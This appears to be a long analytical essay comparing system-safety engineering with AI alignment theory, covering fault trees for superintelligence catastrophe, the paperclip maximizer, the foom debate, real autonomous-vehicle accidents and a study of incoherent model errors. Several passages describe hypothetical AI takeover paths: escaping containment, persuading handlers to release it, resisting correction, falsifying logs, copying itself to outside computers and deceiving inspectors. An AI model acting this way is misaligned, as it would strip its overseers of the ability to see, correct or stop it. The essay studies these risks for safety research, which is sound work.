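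The third part of the standard rates techniques for designing software. It makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1, and rates it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses a "not recommended" technique has to justify the choice and agree the reasons with the assessor. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running, gets the same ratings.

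The entry covers only AI that predicts or corrects faults in a running safety system. It does not ban AI from industry or address superintelligence, but it does document a general distrust of software whose behaviour might change after approval.

Consultants gave customers similar advice. In 2000, one told a mailing list for safety-critical systems that several clients wanted to use neural networks and other machine intelligence in safety-related equipment. The firm's standard answer was not to use them for critical functions. The consultant did not see how to assure a system that changed itself by learning, because a test would apply only to the version tested. Customers were pressing harder for the extra functions, and the consultant feared that they would eventually go ahead without the safety community.

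The US Air Force had the same difficulty ten years later. According to a 2010 report quoted by MIRI (2014), engineers could already develop highly autonomous systems but lacked suitable methods for checking them, so only relatively simple ones could be certified.

The rules are well documented, but their effect on the superintelligence debate is an inference. Keeping an unpredictable component out of a reactor is a sensible safety measure, but it also gave many engineers little reason to study how to make learning systems safe. The standard applied to safety functions in industrial equipment, so a research laboratory could build any AI without having it assessed.

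### Doubts about superintelligence

Many engineers may have thought superintelligence was too remote to bother with. The best documentation for this comes from much later. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, give three reasons for doubting the usual analysis of existential threats to humanity.

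Bloomfield and Rushby would rather study the harm that people could do with systems a little better than today's, and they call the emphasis on speculative long-term risks "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture". They argue that such threats, even if improbable, would require an enormous amount of assurance, whereas regulators concentrate on trivial tests and on protections built into the models. They expect that real protection would have to come from outside the system and might even involve coordinated physical destruction. They also think the threats are remote, because current technology is a long way from real intelligence, and they argue that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence as such.

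The judgement that superintelligence was remote has held up worst, because AI has become much more capable since then. The argument about outside protection is stronger and does not depend on superintelligence being far away. It would be a good reason for safety engineers to take part.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that "aligning" an opaque model with human intentions is intractable. They would instead have engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards that check its outputs while it runs. For a self-driving car, a conventional program might do the checking. This is harder for a general chatbot, because nobody can easily specify a correct answer, and the checker may have to be an AI too. In that case, they want the checker to be a different kind of AI from the model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

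Scepticism was probably at least as common among engineers in 2005, when AI could do much less and most academics considered AI risk a fringe subject. This is an inference, since two engineers writing in 2025 cannot represent a whole profession twenty years earlier.

### Doubts about the engineers' methods

The theorists had their own doubts about engineering, which are better documented. The most revealing case is *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012), which proposed a field called "AI Safety Engineering". It was written for a philosophy journal and printed there in 2013. Joshua Fox, who was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, is not John Fox.

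Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a safety mechanism that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times. Ideally, each generation of the machine would produce a proof of its own safety for people to check. Like Yudkowsky, they did not trust rules or constraints to control a superintelligent machine, and thought it would have to want to cooperate. They list Weld and Etzioni's paper among imitations and critiques of Asimov's laws.

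They called for research by decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, "among other specialists". Their long reference list contains no textbook on reliability or system safety. The closest entry is a chapter by Diana Spears on assuring the behaviour of adaptive agents, in a NASA series on software engineering. They took their institutional models from medicine and biology, proposing review boards for AI research like those that approve medical experiments and praising the rules biologists had adopted for work on recombinant DNA.

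One of their ideas would nevertheless look familiar to a safety engineer. Until a better solution was available, people could confine the machine and ask it only "safe questions". In their example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to develop and test, and asks the machine which to try first. If exactly one of them works, the time to a cure is:

- True answer: 3 years
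- False answer: 6 years
- No answer, choosing at random: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 years on average

The machine's answer can at worst delay the cure. It did not invent either treatment, so neither can be a trick, and an answer of one or two bits leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Engineers often use the same approach, restricting what a component can do so that its failure causes limited damage. Yampolskiy and Fox considered this approach only a stopgap, since even the machine's electrical currents are a form of contact with the outside world.

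MIRI knew more about engineering and explained why it took a different approach. In an August 2014 post, it divided research on advanced AI into verification, which means developing tools to check that a system matches its specification, and work on requirements, which means asking what people should want from the system and building simplified models of machines that would provide it. MIRI called these complementary but concentrated on requirements because it expected this to improve its understanding of the whole problem and because far fewer people were working on the relevant mathematics.

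It also warned that people who used only the categories of conventional software design might overlook new hazards, such as a machine that deceives its inspectors, which ordinary lists of software faults don't include.

By 2014, the theorists knew some of the outside work. The same post draws on Air Force research, surveys of how to verify AI, and a paper by Rushby on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also lists emergency tripwires and fail-safes among the topics worth studying. The criticism that they cited little outside work applies much better to Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2006 papers and to the Yampolskiy and Fox paper.

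Scepticism on both sides outlasted the early period. In 2026 a systems safety engineer who also argues for taking existential risk from AI seriously reported that people at AI organizations strongly doubted that system safety had much to add to computer science. The engineer also criticized other safety professionals, saying that many do not accept that AI poses a serious risk and many assume that existing methods will carry over to advanced AI without much change. The engineer thinks AI researchers are right to reject that assumption, but that some then reject everything else the profession knows about assurance and organizations.

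This is one person's experience and does not establish what anyone thought in 2005. It is useful because the writer belongs to both groups and has less reason than most to blame only one.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

One test of these explanations is a case where researchers did apply the engineers' methods. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for the whole problem. They worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had earlier helped to model the risk of accidental nuclear war.

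The event at the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. The tree covers machines that emerge from a "takeoff", in which a first AI, called a seed AI, improves itself or builds better successors again and again. The catastrophe occurs only if two things happen:

- A seed AI takes off and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. This requires that such a takeoff is possible, that somebody builds a seed AI, and that containment fails.
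- The resulting superintelligence acts unsafely. This requires that people fail to make its goals safe, that it does not make them safe itself, and that nothing deters it.

All six conditions must hold, so AND gates join them, as with the two cooling pumps. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the risk would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

Efforts to contain the machine and to correct its goals probably do not fail independently. Barrett and Baum distinguish a fast takeoff, which gives people no time to intervene, from a slow one. A fast takeoff would make both efforts harder, much as a flood can disable both pumps. As an extreme case, suppose both efforts fail in every fast takeoff and succeed in every slow one, and the two speeds are equally likely. Each effort still fails half the time, but they always fail together, so the total risk doubles to about 3%.

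Each condition has its own branches. For the seed AI, an OR gate joins three possibilities: a new design, a complete copy of a human brain, or something else. Copying a brain requires an AND gate, because people would have to scan the brain, convert the scan into digital form and then run it. Containment fails if the takeoff goes ahead and the superintelligence is not contained, either because nobody tried or because it escaped. Barrett and Baum's wording is inconsistent here, because they first join failed limits on takeoff and failed containment with "or" and then explain that both have to fail.

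The branch for safe goals is the largest. It covers three approaches: proving mathematically that the goals are safe, training the machine towards good goals as it improves, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways:

- Nobody attempts it.
- The theory behind it is wrong.
- The programmers or the hardware make an error in carrying it out.
- An adversary interferes, such as a rogue member of the team or a rival project.
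- It fails for some other reason.

Each of these can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible failures. Barrett and Baum also mark where people could intervene. For example, a review board might stop a dangerous project, and encouraging safety research might affect each failure differently.

They did not put numbers on any of this, because many of the values were too uncertain. Reliability engineers could have supplied some estimates for coding errors and hardware faults, but nobody could supply the probability that a takeoff is possible, that a superintelligence would escape, that it could be deterred, or that a theory of safe goals is mistaken. More testing of existing parts would not reveal these probabilities.

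Even the structure of the tree was uncertain in places. In a second version of the branch for safe goals, Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that designers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and others. People could take further measures during takeoff. Nobody knew whether any one measure would be enough or whether all of them were necessary, so two gates in the diagram are labelled "AND/OR?".

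As an illustration, suppose each of the four built-in measures independently has a 50% chance of failing, and so do the later measures taken together.

| Built-in measures | Built-in and later measures | Chance that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either group is enough | 3% |
| All four are needed | Either group is enough | 47% |
| Any one is enough | Both groups are needed | 53% |
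| All four are needed | Both groups are needed | 97% |

The individual failures have the same probabilities in every row. An engineer drawing a fault tree for a cooling system would at least know whether the plant needed one pump or two.

Barrett and Baum argue that analysing AI risk is "not fundamentally different" from analysing other technological catastrophes, since all of them involve people, technologies and chains of events. They are right about the structure of the analysis. They built their fault tree from published work without a machine to examine, and it usefully separates questions that people tend to run together, such as whether a machine can be contained and whether it has good goals. But their claim does not hold for calculating probabilities, which is what made fault trees so valuable to the nuclear industry.

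The tree is therefore evidence against the idea that engineers stayed away only because they had nothing to analyse. Barrett and Baum relied heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book, but a risk analyst could have drawn a rougher tree from Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's papers several years earlier. The theorists did not resist the attempt, and Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Soares and Muehlhauser all commented on a draft. The Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with large-scale risks, funded part of the work, which fits the explanation that such studies had lacked a customer.

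The missing numbers remained a problem. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, held after powerful AI systems had become available for study. They find that the older methods still fit poorly because they assume analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways and may hide its errors. The European Union's code of practice now calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models, but it does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on what it means. In one recent adaptation of the nuclear industry's approach, assessors give each risk a band instead of a single probability and must write down their assumptions.

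## System boundaries, operators and organizations

Barrett and Baum's fault tree includes a review board, but only as a possible way to stop a dangerous project. Most early writers on superintelligence wrote even less about system boundaries, operators and organizations, which system safety engineers examine closely.

Where analysts draw the system boundary affects what they can find. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. If the boundary includes only the software, analysts can test its predictions for bias and correct them. If it also includes the police, they can see that officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and that those arrests become data for the next version.

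Operators run or supervise a system in use. They work from their own understanding of how it behaves, which gradually diverges from the designers'. They may depart from the official procedure because they are short of time, or because experience has taught them something the designers never knew. After an accident, almost any such departure can look like operator error.

Organizations decide what a system is for, who may use it and how much to spend on supervising it. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that their defences tend to decay, especially under pressure to cut costs. He thought this decay was predictable, so people could watch for it and manage it.

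### The paperclip maximizer as an agent

The field's best-known thought experiment includes almost nothing about operators or organizations. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that an artificial mind could have an arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. According to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal seems harmless.

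As an agent, the machine has a utility function that counts paperclips. Bostrom gave no figures, but it is easy to invent some. Suppose the machine runs a factory that makes a million paperclips a day and will close in ten years. It could instead try to take over the Earth, which contains about 2 × 10^24 kilograms of iron, enough for 2 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips. If it fails, its owners will destroy it at once. With a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the expected numbers are:

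- Run the factory: 1,000,000 × 3,650 = 3.65 billion paperclips
- Try to take over: 0.000000001 × 2 × 10^27 = 2 × 10^18 paperclips

The machine would make the attempt if its chance of success were at least about two in a billion billion. This result assumes that its goal has no upper limit and that every additional paperclip counts as much as the first.

Bostrom expected the machine to protect its goal, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would. If its owners kept it on an isolated computer with only a text connection, it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

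Bostrom's paperclip story does not explain why a superintelligent machine was making paperclips or who gave it the means to do so. He deliberately defined his subject narrowly. He excluded corporations from his definition of superintelligence because they are too loosely integrated to count as "intellects", and he described the ethical issues as quite distinct from those of existing automation. That left out most of what engineers knew about automation. He did mention one organizational danger, that the creators might build the machine to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

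### The same machine in a factory

A system safety engineer would start with the hazard, which here might be that the machine controls money, materials or equipment without approval, or can use them faster than anyone can take them back. The engineer would then ask how each level of the safety control structure allowed this. Bostrom described no company, so the details of this one are invented.

The sales director promised a customer as many paperclips as the plant could make, and an engineer turned the promise into the machine's objective. Neither set a maximum, because the plant had never made too many. At first the machine only proposed purchases, and a clerk approved each one. After six months without a bad order, the purchasing manager let it spend up to $10,000 by itself, and later $1 million, because approvals were slowing production. Each step looked sensible at the time, as is typical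 of the drift Rasmussen described.

The operators' stop button stops only the wire-cutting machines. It doesn't affect the machine's bank account or the contracts it has signed with other plants. A warehouse worker who notices deliveries going to an address that isn't on the company's list can report this only to a help desk that the machine runs.

Managers receive figures for output, cost per paperclip and late deliveries, all of which improve as the machine acquires more plants, so in their process model the project is going well. The plant manager could suspend the project, but would lose a bonus and owe the customer a penalty. The regulator visits once a year to inspect the guards on the cutting machines, and no agency is responsible for what a purchasing program may buy.

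This analysis suggests fairly ordinary precautions, such as a production limit, a spending limit that only someone outside purchasing can raise, and an independent count of what the company owns. Dobbe lists three of Leveson's principles for designing controls that people share with automation, and all three apply. Operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, enough time and feedback to act in small steps, and a chance to see and reverse an error before it does serious harm.

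| | The machine as an agent | The machine in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Why an open-ended goal favours a takeover, and why the machine would resist correction | How it got money and machinery, which warnings reached nobody, and who had a reason not to stop it |
| Misses | Who chose the goal, who extended the machine's powers, and how many chances people had to notice | Why it would look for a way around each new limit, and why its records might be false |
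| Suggests | A better goal, or an agent that accepts correction | Limits, independent checks, and a stop that also cuts off money and contracts |

The factory's precautions are more useful the more slowly the machine gains power. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. If the machine doubles what it controls every day and the managers meet every 30 days, what it controls grows by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, between meetings. If doubling takes a year, the growth between meetings is about 6%, and an attentive manager has plenty of time to respond.

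### One machine or a whole economy

The early community's own dispute about boundaries also centred on speed. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. They called this sudden growth "foom", and MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer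 professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many developers who shared standards and learned from information that leaked between them. He thought the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but that no single project would get far ahead. By his estimate, a machine would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person to take over the world, which would require more than 33 doublings from human level. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it only about a million times (2^20).

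Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like cheaper humans, and that Hanson never examined what was inside them. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. A redesigned mind might differ from ours by at least as much, so counting it as some number of workers would be misleading. An AI that rewrote itself would also be improving the process that made the improvements, which earlier inventors could not do to their own brains. He thought this could happen within weeks, though his argument would still hold if it took two years.

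Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about institutions. Hanson wanted AI developers to show that they could pay for any plausible harm, perhaps through insurance, as he thought pit bull owners should. Insurers would then test for dangerous behaviour and slow development where necessary. He expected AIs to leave humans alone because killing humans would threaten the property rights that AIs would rely on to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to exclude humans from the legal system, since humans would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them.

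Hanson's institutions have a weakness even on his own assumptions, because liability deters a company only up to what it and its insurers can pay, and nobody could collect on an insurance policy against human extinction. His exchange with Yudkowsky about timing was more useful. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". They were now disagreeing about what outsiders would be able to see, which an engineer would call a question about feedback.

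Hanson used idealized agents as freely as Yudkowsky did, and remarked that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. So the theory of rational choice did not by itself limit the analysis to one machine. Yudkowsky set that limit because he believed a single machine could outgrow everything around it before anyone reacted. Hanson drew a wider boundary that included insurers, courts and competitors, but not operators. He treated firms as black boxes too, leaving out the people inside them who might be asleep, overworked or afraid to report a problem.

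### The driver who did not take over

Later critics used real accidents to argue that AI researchers had drawn the boundary too tightly. In a workshop paper that dates from about 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described in 2016 and compared each with actual cases. Their argument, which Dobbe repeated at greater length in 2022, goes roughly like this:

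1. Safety depends on how all the parts of a system interact, including its people and organizations.
2. AI safety researchers mostly study the model, its objective and its training.
3. Investigators of real accidents find important causes outside the model.
4. Research on the model alone will therefore not make AI systems safe.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. The car was not designed to recognize a crossing truck, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have taken over at any time but did nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design let drivers rely too much on the automation, and that monitoring how they handled the steering wheel was a poor way to ensure they were paying attention.

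This is almost the opposite of the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues worried about a machine with a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The Tesla had no such reason and its controls worked, but the person responsible for using them did not know they were needed, so even perfect corrigibility would not have prevented the crash.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how their drivers behaved, but they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Dobbe later wrote, more carefully, that the board named the driver's role as the probable cause and listed the company's poor risk assessment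 and supervision as contributing factors, which it attributed to the company's safety culture. The passage Dobbe quotes from the board supports the later account.

Raji and Dobbe's medical example is weaker. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept it from learning from patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe add that it would not have adapted to a new drug in 2018 whose trial included only four lung cancer patients. That drug cannot be why the centre broke with IBM, because their own source on the break dates from 2017. Doctors never trusted the program enough to use it on patients, so this looks more like an organization catching a bad product than like an accident.

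The third premise is true of the two cars, but the model still matters. Software that recognized the truck or the pedestrian would probably have saved both people, and better supervision might have too. The conclusion is true but rather modest, since few researchers would say that work on the model alone is enough. To show that organizations deserve more attention than models, the critics would need many more cases, chosen without regard to what they illustrate. Dobbe's example of the Boeing 737 MAX is also a reason not to expect too much from a strong profession. Aviation is famous for its safety culture, but Boeing bypassed checks under competitive pressure and two aircraft crashed. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

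### Who decides what counts as safe

Even if researchers widened the system boundary, they would still need to know what the system should do, and people may not agree on that. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the machine has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet settled on a standard for the machine to learn. They argue that researchers who try to teach machines human values tend to assume uncertainty when they often face indeterminacy, and that more mathematics will not help resolve it.

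Dobbe describes a Dutch scandal in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, partly on the basis of a system that classified them by risk. Many fell deeply into debt and some lost their homes. A designer of such a system has to decide how many innocent families it may accuse for each real fraud it catches, and data about fraud cannot settle that question.

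Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they matter to a similar degree but are not equal and neither is better. Parity closely resembles the preferential gap in Thornley's objection to the coherence argument. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected have to deliberate, and that developers should treat dissent as feedback. An objection from someone the designers never thought to consult may be the only sign that the specification is wrong.

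Yudkowsky had considered a version of this problem. In the 2008 debate he insisted that programmers should not give an AI their own values, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The AI should work out what humanity would want after enough reflection and act on whatever had the most coherent support. Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would regard an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Dobbe and colleagues could object similarly, because the people affected would have no say while the machine was being built.

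Their argument is weaker for the worst outcomes, because people already know without deliberating that nobody should turn the planet into paperclips. But they might well need to deliberate about who may take a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing so, and for what benefit.

### Context that the model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reach a stronger conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay mainly about misuse. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. A malicious user can leave the intended use out of the request, so the model often lacks the information needed to refuse reliably. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model.

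Phishing is hard to prevent by making a model refuse requests. A message that asks someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline looks like ordinary office email, and the harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write such messages only by refusing to write emails. It is better to improve the filters that scan incoming mail and block dangerous websites. Companies that host models can also examine an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests. This is much easier than judging each request alone.

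Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title. They say it applies "less strongly" to accidents, and they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

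The premise that a model lacks context was most plausible for models that only answered questions. A model that builds the website for a fraud, writes the email and sends it to a list of strangers has information about most of the scheme. The argument also assumes that the danger comes from a malicious user and an obedient machine, but a paperclip maximizer would be dangerous even without a malicious user. Filters and account checks might still limit what it could do, but it would take them into account and try to get around them.

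### A machine that acts back

The most serious reply to the system-safety critics is that, even if their diagram is right, the AI at the bottom might be able to influence everything above it. In 2026 a researcher who had modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute published an essay on how to apply Leveson's methods to AI. It describes how an AI could weaken a controller's ability to sense, understand, decide or act, at any level of the control structure.

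A company sees what its AI is doing mainly through logs, so an AI that falsified them would leave the company with a wrong process model. If the AI copied itself to outside computers, those copies would produce no logs, and the company would have trouble stopping them. Lobbying could affect what regulators understand or choose to do, and propaganda could affect voters. Automating research can reduce the number of people on a project, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers and lets one foolish or corrupt person do more damage.

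In the paperclip factory, all the precautions depend on records that the machine could change or on people it could persuade. The purchasing manager may have raised the machine's spending limit because it made a good case. Adding more levels of management helps little if they all read the same false records, just as a third pump would have helped little in a flooded room.

The essay describes loss of control as a series of breaches that make further breaches easier. This gives people several points at which to intervene, so control structures may still be useful. This account is more informative than Bostrom's sudden takeover if events take months, but much less so if they take hours. The essay also suggests using AI to strengthen oversight, for example by tracing which system did what, though those tools would also have to be trustworthy.

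### Organizations that can correct their machines

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety, explains in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* why a good organization might not be enough. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Engineers at his old firm knew exactly what a sensor had to measure, how often and how accurately. Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one yet. An AI like this would be valuable because it did things its owners could not specify.

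Such an AI would also have to behave well the first time it had a chance to seize power, even if it had always done well in safe tests. Byrnes therefore thinks engineers' habits of deep understanding and thorough testing are the bare minimum, even though nobody knows how to apply them here. One commenter objected that high reliability on narrow tasks would still be worth having. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

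A system safety engineer could reply that a hazard analysis needs only constraints on what the machine must never do, which are easier to write than a full specification. Byrnes anticipates this reply and says that nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law". A company can write that rule, pay inspectors and protect people who report violations, but it will still need a machine it can correct when the inspectors find a violation.

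Yudkowsky put even more weight on the technical problem. Asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons, he said technical, and that everybody would still die if the social situation were vastly better. But he based this partly on the claim that even several cooperating projects could not keep somebody else from building the machine a few months or years later, which sounds at least partly like a coordination problem. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, similarly complained that many proposed regulations do not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

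Some alignment theorists did think about organizations in detail. In November 2017, shortly after the early period, Yudkowsky described what a trustworthy AI project would need in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He graded each requirement from "token" upwards:

- Trustworthy command: at the adequate level, every board member understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical staff may have a way to erase the disks if it suddenly decides to release the AI.
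- Closure: staff can keep research secret, even from colleagues who don't need to know it.
- Operational security: at the token level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the adequate level, a major government can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.
- Commitment to the common good: leaders care about more than their own country or company, and put not destroying humanity first.
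- Alignment mindset: a technical leader with deep understanding of the problem has almost unlimited influence, and the project writes down its safety assumptions and monitors whether they are true.
- Resources: the project is far enough ahead of less careful rivals to take its time.

If two projects merge, the result is only as secure as the weaker one. A system safety engineer would approve of that rule and of monitoring the assumptions, and would find the attention to who has the authority to stop the work familiar. The document is clear evidence that some agent theorists did consider institutions.

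The structure it describes is still very different from Leveson's. Hers depends on information moving upwards and outwards, through incident reports, audits and complaints, to people who can overrule the project. Yudkowsky wanted to keep information in, and treated boards, governments and the United Nations mostly as possible threats. He thought there would be a period of at least a year when anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. If he was right, secrecy was essential, but it also left few people around to point out a leader's mistakes. He once wrote that giving a new project the right mindset essentially required trusting him or Nate Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano, whereas a safety engineer would want to know who could overrule them.

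### What should "AI safety" cover?

The boundaries of the research field are also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They defend this definition against two narrower ones, one limited mainly to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

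Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by how well it explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and by whether adopting it would help reduce harm. A definition limited to catastrophes does badly on the first test because much of the field's technical work applies to both ordinary and extreme harms. A language model, for example, can produce hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. A definition limited to engineering would exclude theoretical work on why an intelligent agent might seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous, agentic AI.

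That last claim is a little too strong, since computer security specialists already deal with opponents who adapt.

The argument from reducing harm is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a field that chooses projects purely on merit with fields that rule some out in advance, and the first naturally does better. But people who focus on catastrophes usually believe they are choosing on merit, because they think the possible losses are enormous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that such work will not turn out to deserve special priority. Their definition cannot settle who is right, though under it both sides would at least have to defend their estimates. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

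Even this broad definition leaves out some of what the critics care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy mostly outside AI safety because these are not naturally questions about harm. Under their definition, AI safety would cover how the paperclip factory's machine got its spending limit raised and what damage followed. It would mostly leave to another field whether the purchasing manager had any right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf. Dobbe and colleagues, however, regard such questions as central to making AI safe.

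## Do failures of real AI models look like wrong goals or industrial accidents?

Agent theorists and safety engineers would expect AI to fail in different ways. If an advanced AI resembles an expected-utility maximizer with a mistaken utility function, it should go wrong in the same direction every time, and more effectively as it becomes more capable. If it resembles complicated industrial equipment, its failures should depend on particular combinations of circumstances, and investigators should find much of the explanation in the organization around it. Nobody could check either expectation in 2007. By 2026, researchers could run a model on the same task many times, alter its beliefs, and read records of cases where it had done real harm.

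### Consistent and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The research came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It built on an informal survey in which one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had one set of people rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another set rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. Because these rankings were only impressions, the researchers looked for something they could measure.

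The researchers gave a model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and looked at how its errors were distributed. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

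incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no common direction. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the randomness in its text generation. In some tests, they also varied the sample questions that came before the real one.

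Suppose two models each write a program many times, and four automatic tests check every attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and the target is 1 on all four.

- Model A always fails the fourth test. Its average results are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so bias² is 1/4 = 0.25, variance is 0 and incoherence is 0.
- Model B fails one test in each attempt, and each test equally often. Its average is 0.75 on every test, so bias² is 0.25² = 0.0625 and variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75.

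Both models fail a quarter of the tests, but Model A resembles a programmer who has misunderstood a requirement, while Model B resembles a careless programmer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models with up to 32 billion adjustable values. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
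- real programming problems (SWE-bench), scored much as in the example
- questions about AI safety, with and without a list of answers to choose from
- an artificial task in which small networks imitated a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function

For the multiple-choice questions, a related formula uses the probability a model assigns to each option. Two other versions of the formula gave similar results.

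### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Their most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted, in every task and model they measured. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time they asked it about being disconnected, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would consistently resist being turned off.

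The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on MMLU questions of every difficulty. As size increased, the remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they became more scattered or changed little, though this trend was noisy.

The artificial task was the closest to a deliberate attempt to build a maximizer, because the networks learned from examples of a program taking steps towards a known goal. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

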